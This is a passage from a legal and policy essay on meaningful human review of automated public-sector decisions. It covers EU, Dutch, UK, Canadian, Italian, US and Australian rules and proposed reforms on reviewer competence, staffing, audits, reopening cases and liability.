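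SCHUFA was about private contracts, but its reasoning probably extends to public authorities. Suppose a tax office calculates a fraud score and a municipality stops the housing benefit of nearly everyone who scores above 80. Both bodies could say that a caseworker in the municipality makes the decision. A court that followed SCHUFA would consider how much the score determined the result, and could well find that the tax office had already made the decision.

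The court did not explain how strongly someone has to draw on a score. A low override rate would not settle the matter, because a court would also have to know what else the caseworkers looked at, how long they took, and whether they could realistically have reached a different result.

### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to make these requirements more concrete in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation paper from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final guidance to 23 July. The consultation paper covers both fixed-rule software and machine learning, and the authority thinks meaningful intervention is generally easy to organise for fixed rules. That may be too optimistic, given how long Australian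 officials applied the wrong rules.

According to the paper, reviewers need to know enough to make the decision themselves and to understand in general how the software reaches its result. It also raises the question of whether they know basic statistics. If no one can be an expert in both the decision and the software, the paper recommends a "team-in-the-loop", in which caseworkers and technical colleagues review decisions together.

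Reviewers must also be able to use information that the software does not have. In one of the paper's examples, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. Software may treat the blank as suspicious, but a reviewer can find out the reason for it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that if reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated.

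If the caseworker reviewing the September stop sees only "income 2,000, limit 1,500" and a button to confirm, clicking it would probably not take the decision outside Article 22. The office would then need a law that permits it to automate the decision. The review might be meaningful if the caseworker had access to the wage data and the power to keep paying.

Reviewers with formal authority also need to know how to use it. In another example, a manager receives an automatic warning about an employee's performance and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system. Reviewers need enough time too, although the paper gives no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision.

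Some of the advice is about keeping reviewers alert. An authority can have them decide a few cases before they see the software's result, then compare the two. It can also mix randomly chosen people in with those the software has selected, so that reviewers cannot assume something is wrong with every file. The order of the files can matter too. If reviewers work through an alphabetical list of towns, people in Amsterdam may be more likely to be investigated than people in Zoetermeer.

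*Better decision-making with AI* (2025), published by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is an aid rather than a law, and the regulator stresses that it is not a checklist. The regulator also acknowledges that the guidance does not settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly. The SCHUFA judgment answers part of the first question.

### Selecting people for checks

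Much public automation only selects people for an official to check, and the Dutch regulator has set stricter conditions for this use. Its advice on tax and benefits accepts that authorities may select people this way without a specific law if an official then meaningfully reviews each case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Those authorities must also have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and must reassess it periodically.

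The following August, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the Dutch tax authority for a plan to check its selection tools against such conditions. The selection must have no significant consequences until a person has reviewed the case, and it must not automatically cause other significant harm. An office that suspends a payment while the file awaits review would break the first condition, however good the review is. The tax authority did something similar in the childcare benefits affair.

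According to the response from the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst), the regulator was concerned that the authority could not yet sufficiently show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, and that it did not regularly investigate whether discrimination could occur. The regulator was also concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority had so far been unable to show that it did.

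Those last two possibilities are very different for the people affected, but an authority that cannot tell them apart has a problem either way. This was one of the most closely watched tax authorities in Europe, several years after a scandal over exactly this kind of selection. The episode suggests that a regulator can find weak oversight under existing law, but that doing so is slow and may lead first to a request for a plan.

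### Has the GDPR changed?

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in its original form. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. That proposal is separate from the AI Act changes, which the European Parliament approved in June, according to its *AI Act* (2026).

The Commission wanted to turn the right not to be subject to an automated decision into a statement of when such decisions are allowed. In a position paper on the package, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automation could become the default and human intervention could become a formality. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

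The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept another of the proposed changes. It would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automation easier for banks and insurers, but it should make little difference to a benefits office, which relies on a law rather than a contract.

The EU member states agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. Parliament had not done so by 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes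 as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

### Rules in other countries

Governments answer the same questions differently in five other sets of rules. Two of these are internal government policies, and Italy's law adds to the EU rules.

| Rules | Who must be competent, and in what | Power of the human | Fixed-rule software | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No express requirement | To intervene if the person affected asks | Covered | Data protection regulator and courts |
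| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Staff who review or explain the system, in its design and functions | To make the final decision if the impact is high | Covered | Departments and the Treasury Board |
| Italy: Law 132/2025 | Public employees who use AI, in general skills | To make the decision | Not covered if it is not AI | National AI agencies; administrative courts for single decisions |
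| New York: LOADinG Act, as signed in 2024 | Reviewers, in the system's risks, limits and functions | To approve, refuse or change a decision | Covered | No dedicated regulator; agencies report to the governor and legislature |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI, in interpreting its output and managing risks | To oversee and intervene as the use requires | Not covered | Agencies' chief AI officers and the White House budget office |

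The UK has moved furthest from the original Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records behind a disability claim.

The UK's act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", but gives little detail on what makes involvement meaningful. Anyone judging whether it was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can add further rules by regulation. A benefits office could lawfully stop a payment without human review, but then have to provide a reviewer if the claimant objects. The act does not expressly require that reviewer to have any particular knowledge.

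Canada ties its requirements to the consequences of the decision. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment places each system on one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must be involved at defined points and make the final decision. Training requirements also increase, from documentation at the second level to compulsory courses at the third and recurring courses with proof of completion at the fourth.

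This is more precise than the AI Act's "necessary" training, and it applies to fixed-rule software too. However, if a department rates the effect of stopping housing benefit as moderate and reversible, its software can stop payments without anyone looking at them. A claimant could be evicted in the meantime, which might not be reversible. The directive is also an internal policy, so the government checks its own compliance, and a department that ignores it faces no fine.

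Italy's law allows public bodies to use AI only to support a decision. The official keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result. Public bodies must take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use AI responsibly, but have to pay for them from existing budgets.

That combination is risky for the official, and Wagner lists heavy personal liability as one sign of quasi-automation. The law assigns the responsibility regardless, while the time and training depend on the money the office can find. Italy has older case law on software that is not AI. In 2019, its highest administrative court heard a dispute over software that assigned teachers to schools, and ruled that a person must be able to check, confirm or refute an automated decision.

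New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, originally contained the clearest definition of a competent reviewer. It required "meaningful human review" of systems that state agencies use for benefits and other decisions with a material effect on people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limits and functions, be trained to use it, and have authority to change its decisions. An amendment in early 2025 appears to have removed most of this, leaving mainly an inventory of the state's AI systems and a duty to disclose tools used in employment decisions. The definition is still a useful model, but reviewers in New York probably cannot rely on it.

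### Human review as a way out

In the US federal government, the strictest duties depend on how much a decision relies on AI. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, train the people who operate them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

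AI counts as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This wording gives agencies an incentive to emphasise their human reviewers, because if an officer reviews every output, the agency can argue that the officer's judgement is the principal basis and that the AI only assists.

In 2026, critics accused the Department of Homeland Security, which handles border control and immigration enforcement, of using human review as a reason not to apply the stricter rules, which require trained reviewers and proper oversight.

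The argument holds when an officer receives a tip from the software, investigates independently and decides on the solid evidence they find. It would be hard to defend for an officer who sees little except the output and has a few seconds to approve it. Both officers have the same job title and place in the process, so an agency would have to show how its officers actually use the output.

The EU court faced a similar argument in SCHUFA, where the credit agency argued that the bank was the real decision-maker. The court looked at what usually happened after a low score. To apply that test, the Department of Homeland Security would compare what officers decide with and without the output in similar cases. If the output largely determines their decisions, the stricter rules should apply even though a person signs each one.

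## Which remaining problems could legislation solve?

More rules requiring human oversight may not help. Green (2021) examined 41 laws and policy documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and found that people mostly can't do what they require. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's output. The other seven require meaningful human input, for example from staff who understand the system and can overrule it.

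According to Green, there is no good evidence for any of these approaches. A ban on fully automated decisions achieves little if officials approve every output. Officials with discretion often make the wrong choice about which outputs to override, and explanations do not reliably help them do better. Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a faulty system look safe. The agency can then adopt software it would otherwise have had to defend, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the software fails.

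Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval.

A law that required reviewers to catch at least 70% of a system's errors would also have to set a minimum number of planted errors per test, because a team could score 80% on a small test by luck.

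Such a test would take 300 hours, or two months of one person's time, if two experienced officials each spent half an hour on each of 200 files to establish the right answers and the reviewers then spent half an hour on each file. An office that makes 12,000 decisions a month could spare that time, but a municipality that makes 400 would have to share the test with others.

A harder objection is that a strict test for new software does nothing about bad human decisions. Where officials wrongly refuse many claims, mediocre software with mediocre oversight could still be an improvement. The law should therefore require a comparison of the software and its reviewers with the current procedure, not with perfection. Green's claim that people cannot provide this oversight also looks too general now. The students in the Dutch permit experiment caught at least half of the wrong suggestions, and children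 in Northampton County seem to have done better once supervisors saw a risk score. But neither result shows that reviewers in another office would succeed, which is a reason to test them there.

The approval stage is weaker. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt after officials had deleted references to averaging from the proposal, so approval is worth little unless the approving body sees the legal advice and the test results. Publication does not guarantee understanding either. Canada's immigration department published an impact assessment and a peer review of the software that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that applicants still relied on each other's experiences to guess how decisions were made. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants,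 and some may never have looked for the documents. Still, a public review needs someone who can explain the evidence to the people affected.

Green's proposal is also poorly suited to fixed-rule software. With the program that stopped the September payment, someone would have needed to check the software against the statute before testing the people who reviewed its decisions.

### Bills in Britain and Australia

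Two private members' bills show what more detailed legislation could look like. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced the British one in September 2024, and the House of Lords passed it on 7 February 2025, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of debates. It got no further than its first reading in the Commons (Westminster Brief). The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026 (Hansard, 2026), because bills that have not passed both Houses by then do not become law unless Parliament makes special arrangements (Alliance News, 2026). There seems to be no successor so far.

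Computer Weekly reported that the government had said its own data reforms and its transparency standard for algorithms already covered the concerns. The Conservative opposition found the bill too broad and bureaucratic. The Earl of Effingham argued that it required a new assessment for every update, although systems often change daily, and preferred a duty to have regard to five general principles. His argument overstates the burden, at least for the bill as introduced, which required a new assessment only when a system's functionality or scope changed. Five general principles would also have given a benefits office little guidance on details such as how long to keep its logs.

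Clause 7 of the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* would normally have required authorities to keep logs for at least five years, compared with six months under the AI Act. If software advised an official, the logs would also have had to record whether the official followed the advice.

However, clause 2 exempted systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas", if staff would otherwise do the calculation by hand and fully understand it. The benefits office could have argued that its program only divides by 12 and compares two figures. An office that gets the statute wrong arguably does not fully understand the calculation, but the office would have made that judgement itself, before anyone had found the mistake. A better exemption would depend on the consequences for the claimant, not on how simple the arithmetic is.

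Australia is still deciding how to regulate automated government decisions. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Until now, parliament has authorised automated decisions one law at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* counts 46 such authorisations in primary legislation, some with detailed safeguards and others that only give permission. A public consultation drew 20 short survey responses and more than 40 submissions, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

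Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September without waiting for the government's framework (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the government still had not committed to safeguards. That is compatible with July's announcement, since a minister can develop a framework without promising what will be in it.

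According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP's bill would set up a public register and require a risk assessment before automation, an explanation for the person affected, and the ability for a human to override high-risk systems. At least 23 agencies were automating decisions, but only four disclosed this on their websites, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The bill was before parliament in September, but a private member's bill rarely passes without government support.

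### Competence and staffing

The AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence but doesn't define it. A law could specify that they must understand the legislation behind the decision, including any discretion it allows, as well as the system's known faults and the data it never receives. It could also require reviewers to pass a test on sample cases before they start and after each major change.

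The British bill was only a partial model for this. Clause 6 would have required officials who apply the final decision to have the authority and competence to challenge the system's output. It would also have required training in the "design, function, and risks of the system", but not in the law the system applies. The GDPR is a better model because it requires data protection officers to have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. Every public authority it covers must appoint one, except courts acting in their judicial role. A legislature could just as easily require officials who review housing-benefit decisions to know housing-benefit law.

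Staffing is harder to legislate for, but some laws do address it. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires companies that organise people's work through software, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, to provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee their automated decisions. German law is more specific about a different job, providing that a full-time official who acts as a legal guardian should be responsible for no more than 50 children.

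A fixed number of minutes would suit automated decisions less well. Half an hour may be far too long to check a parking permit and far too short for a disability claim. Managers may also treat a legal minimum as the normal amount. The law could avoid these problems by requiring each authority to publish the number of decisions, the hours available for review, and the detection rate in its latest test. If the published figures showed that an office allowed six minutes for each decision, a claimant's lawyer could use them to argue that the review was not meaningful.

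Publishing the figures does not fund more reviewers. If a legislature requires publication without providing money, as Italy did with its training duty, the requirement will mostly produce paperwork.

### Overseers who fear for their jobs

The Platform Work Directive also protects people who oversee a platform's automated decisions. They must have the authority to override those decisions, and their employer may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing that job. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Someone who reviews the suspension of a delivery rider's account may therefore have clearer protection than a caseworker who reviews a decision to stop a family's rent support. Extending the same wording to public authorities would be one of the easiest reforms to draft.

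Legislation could give system reviewers a position similar to that of data protection officers under the GDPR. Nobody may instruct these officers how to do their tasks, they report directly to the highest level of management, and their employer may not dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. Similar rules would keep reviewers independent of the manager who promised savings from the system. Several authorities can also share one officer, which would suit small municipalities.

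Managers could still remove an incompetent reviewer, because the protection only prevents removal for carrying out the task. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice accepted stricter German protection against dismissal for data protection officers, but only if an employer can still dismiss one who no longer has the necessary professional qualities. On the same principle, a reviewer could lose the role for repeatedly failing tests, but not solely for overriding the software more often than colleagues do.

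Retaliation by an employer is difficult to prove, particularly if the punishment is a missed promotion or a tedious transfer. The EU's Whistleblower Directive therefore presumes that harm suffered after a protected report was retaliation, and the employer has to prove another reason. The directive covers breaches of certain EU laws, so a caseworker's warning about national housing benefit would often fall outside it unless the country has extended it.

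Job protection would not have been enough in Robodebt, where the compliance officer Colleen Taylor spoke up and her superiors ignored her. A law would also have to require a written answer to each warning by a deadline, and require unanswered warnings to be sent to an outside body. The Platform Work Directive does part of this by requiring platforms to take steps, such as changing the system or ending its use, when their oversight finds a high risk of discrimination.

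### Information that suppliers hold

An authority can often get what it needs through the contract, if it asks before signing. Abbasi and colleagues describe how to turn a principle such as human control into testable terms. Some terms are mandatory requirements, such as an override function or a log of both the recommendation and the final decision. Others are criteria for comparing bids, such as how easily caseworkers understand the explanations. The rest are conditions for acceptance, which representative users test in realistic scenarios before the authority takes delivery. The authority can also reserve the right to approve updates. Abbasi and colleagues have not tried the scheme in a real purchase, and it assumes the buyer has enough expertise to write the terms.

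A small municipality has little bargaining power, so a law that binds every public buyer would help it. Clause 8 of the British bill would have prohibited authorities from using a system if contracts, technical measures or intellectual property prevented its effective assessment. The bill would also have required suppliers to disclose their evaluations, including those of any general-purpose model inside the product.

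The supplier may not have the information either. Faculty helped to build the planning tool PlanAssist on Google's Gemini, and has no obvious way to hand over the inner workings of Google's model. A court that read clause 8 strictly might have kept councils from buying any tool built on a closed model. On a more sensible reading, councils would need permission to run their own test cases, the instructions given to the model, the version history, and notice before the model changes. They could use these to assess the tool without having Google's weights.

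The law can require suppliers to show their code to an auditor bound by confidentiality without requiring them to publish it. This matters because suppliers who fear for their trade secrets may raise prices or stop bidding.

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio had asked for the code after finding that the program was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount. The government had refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts had agreed. The Supreme Court held that neither interest automatically outweighs the public's right to know how such a program applies the law, and that secrecy is not the only way to keep software secure.

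BOSCO follows fixed rules, so its code contains those rules. For the September stop, equivalent access to the code would have let any programmer find the division by 12. Such access would be much less useful for a statistical model, whose code may reveal almost nothing without the trained weights and the data. The state also owned the BOSCO software, and a private supplier's claim to secrecy could be stronger in a future case. Authorities that want to avoid that dispute can buy the code, or at least the right to disclose it, from the start.

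### Statutes that software cannot apply faithfully

Some errors begin in the statute. If a law refers to "income in that month" without defining income, a programmer has to choose a definition. Denmark tries to prevent this by requiring its ministries, since July 2018, to check whether new bills are ready for digital administration. The principles they follow favour simple rules, shared definitions and, where suitable, automatic processing. For housing benefit, a Danish drafter might define income as the wages the employer reported for the calendar month. Under that definition, the programmer could not have used an annual average.

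However, a clear rule can still be wrong. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, counts the wages a person receives in each monthly assessment period, using employers' reports to the tax office. This is easy to automate, but when a payday fell on a weekend, some employers paid early, so two monthly salaries could fall into one period and none into the next. Four women who lost money this way went to court. The government argued, among other things, that an exception would be difficult and expensive to build into the automated system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational not to provide for such cases. Drafters who define a term to suit a database therefore need to test it on real pay patterns before the bill passes.

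Drafting for automation may also remove discretion, because a hardship clause is difficult to program. A statute can address this by specifying which of its conditions software may decide and which need a person. For example, software could compare income with the limit, while only a person could decide that there is no hardship. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts the government's bills, notes in its guidance that parliamentary committees expect primary legislation to identify which decisions software may make. It also suggests that agencies consider excluding the review of other decisions from automation. Chaney's bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements.

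This is disputed in Australia, where iTnews reported criticism of a bill that would let software make "evaluative determinations" about disability support. Monique Ryan, who seconded Chaney's bill, argued that averages are unsuitable for decisions about health and disability because people's circumstances differ so much. An outright ban on automating discretion might still be too strict where the software can only help the applicant. Applicants do not need protection from a program that automatically grants a hardship payment when it finds an eviction notice, though the authority should check that the program does not favour some groups over others.

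Australian statutes also tend to name a responsible person. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the software's decision usually counts as that of a nominated person, such as the minister or the head of the department. That person has to answer for the decision but may never have looked at the rule behind it, and a departmental head with dozens of automated systems probably has not.

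It would be more useful for the nominated person to check the software whenever parliament amends a provision it applies. The law could forbid the software to make decisions against people under that provision until this official has confirmed in writing that it matches the new text. Such a rule would have caught the error in the Australian benefits system, which kept cancelling payments after "must" became "may" in the law. The British bill would have missed that error, because it required a new assessment when the system changed, and in the Australian case only the law had changed.

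Parliaments sometimes change benefits at short notice, and an authority may not be ready in time. Because the restriction would cover only adverse decisions, payments could continue in the meantime. The authority would lose some money on people who are no longer entitled, which would give it a reason to hurry. If the new law reduces a benefit for everyone, continuing to pay the old amount could be expensive, and parliament would have to allow time for reprogramming before the change takes effect.

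### Courts, ombudsmen and auditors

Outside reviewers need access and staff who understand the material they receive. The Netherlands Court of Audit had both when it examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. An audit office can do this work without waiting for a complaint, and it can examine both simple and complex software.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects and fairness. Chaney's bill would make the Commonwealth Ombudsman responsible for reviews and audits. One advantage is that people already know to complain to the Ombudsman, but officials misled it about Robodebt. A new power to audit should therefore include a right to run test cases in the live program. If the Ombudsman had entered a test case with six months of wages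 and six months without, it could have seen the income averaging for itself. The Royal Commission also recommended a statutory duty for department heads to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

An ombudsman cannot use such powers without specialists. One shared office could employ them, and courts could also ask it for a neutral expert. Otherwise, a judge may have to rely on an expert from the authority, or from the company that sold it the software.

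Courts in England presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This spares people from having to prove that every clock and cash machine works. But it contributed to the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The defendants could hardly produce evidence of faults that only the Post Office and its supplier knew about. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the rule for criminal trials. In benefit cases, a law could require the authority to disclose the known faults in the version of the software it used, and to prove that this version was working if the claimant raises a plausible doubt.

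Authorities would object that every claimant would then demand a technical investigation. If the law required them to keep one list of known faults for each version of a system and attach it to the file, they could answer most such demands with little work. The EU has moved more slowly. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted rules of evidence to AI (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*).

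### Reopening similar cases

Suppose the averaging error cost 800 claimants 2,520 euros each, or about two million euros in total. If 2% of them appeal and win, the office pays 16 people about 40,000 euros in total and keeps the rest. An authority that corrects only appealed cases therefore has a financial reason not to look for the others.

British law protects this saving. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, when a court rules that officials misread the law on a benefit, other claimants can generally rely on the ruling only for the period after it. This "anti-test-case rule" makes the cost of losing in court more predictable for the government, but people who were just as entitled as the winner generally receive nothing for the earlier period.

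German law takes nearly the opposite approach. The social security code requires an authority to withdraw an unlawful refusal of benefits even after the deadline for objecting has passed, and normally to pay up to four years of arrears. But an authority that finds an error in one case does not generally have to search all its other files for the same error.

Legislation could require an authority that learns of a software fault to find every decision made with the same rule and version, recalculate each one within six months, and pay any money owed without waiting for an application. Clause 9 of the British bill would have gone part of the way by letting people challenge a "class of decisions" before an independent dispute resolution service, but someone would still have had to bring the challenge.

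Administrators usually object that decisions must stay final because a benefits office could not function if it had to reopen old cases after each judgment. This is a good objection when officials made the decisions by hand and would have to re-examine each file. It is much weaker here, because a corrected program can recalculate 800 cases overnight from the monthly wage data. To preserve that data, the authority would have to keep logs for at least as long as the period for which it owes arrears.

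Some people gained from the averaging, and a duty to reopen their cases too could leave them in debt for a mistake they did not make. Robodebt is reason enough to limit the duty to corrections in the claimant's favour, at least when the claimant could not have noticed the error.

Recalculation cannot settle questions of discretion, so compensating people for the unlawful Australian cancellations took a lot of reconstruction. Legislation could create a presumption that an official would have used the discretion in the person's favour if the authority kept no record of considering it. Some people would then get money that a careful official would have refused. In Australia, however, the department recommended compensation for about two thirds of the people affected, so a presumption would have added at most the remaining third.

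### Attention, judgement and liability

A legislature can require that reviewers be trained and given half an hour per file, but it cannot ensure that they pay attention. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that a regulator can check whether an employer has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer can catch a mistake. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans with the help of AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using it. The clinicians were already qualified for this work, so it is not obvious that more formal training would have prevented those errors.

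A law that requires tests with planted errors is more useful than one that requires certificates, because the tests measure part of overseers' ability to review decisions. But overseers may learn to recognise the test files, and a test with clear answers measures little of their judgement. Two good caseworkers may disagree, for example, about whether a threatened eviction amounts to hardship. A statute can require them to consider the question and record their reasons, but it cannot ensure that those reasons are good.

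Making overseers personally liable to encourage more careful reviews could easily backfire. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 70% chance that the software was wrong to stop a payment of 420 euros. The claimant should probably get the money. But if the caseworker has to cover any benefit paid in error, restarting the payment carries an expected cost of 126 euros, while confirming the stop costs the caseworker nothing. If overseers were liable only for departing from the software, the effect would be similar in every kind of case, because agreeing would always be the safe choice.

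In Italy, officials can owe the state compensation for losses they cause, and people speak of a "fear of signing" that makes them put off decisions. In 2020 the government temporarily limited this liability to intentional harm for officials who acted, but kept the stricter rule for those who failed to act. The change is better evidence of what legislators believed about officials' behaviour than of the behaviour itself. Still, it is in tension with Italy's newer AI law, which makes the official solely responsible for a decision that software helped to prepare.

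Making the authority liable is a better idea. Under the German constitution, the state generally pays when an official breaches a duty towards someone, and can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence. The claimant is compensated, and caseworkers do not risk their savings if they make an honest mistake in stopping or allowing a payment. Managers may also react defensively, for instance by requiring three signatures for every override. The authority should therefore have to compensate people whose payments it wrongly stops at least as readily as auditors hold it accountable for payments it wrongly makes.

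Stricter supplier liability would cover fewer cases than one might expect. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. As Bauer explains, courts will be able to order disclosure of evidence and to presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A claimant who lost only the September payment could not use it and would have to claim the 420 euros from the authority.
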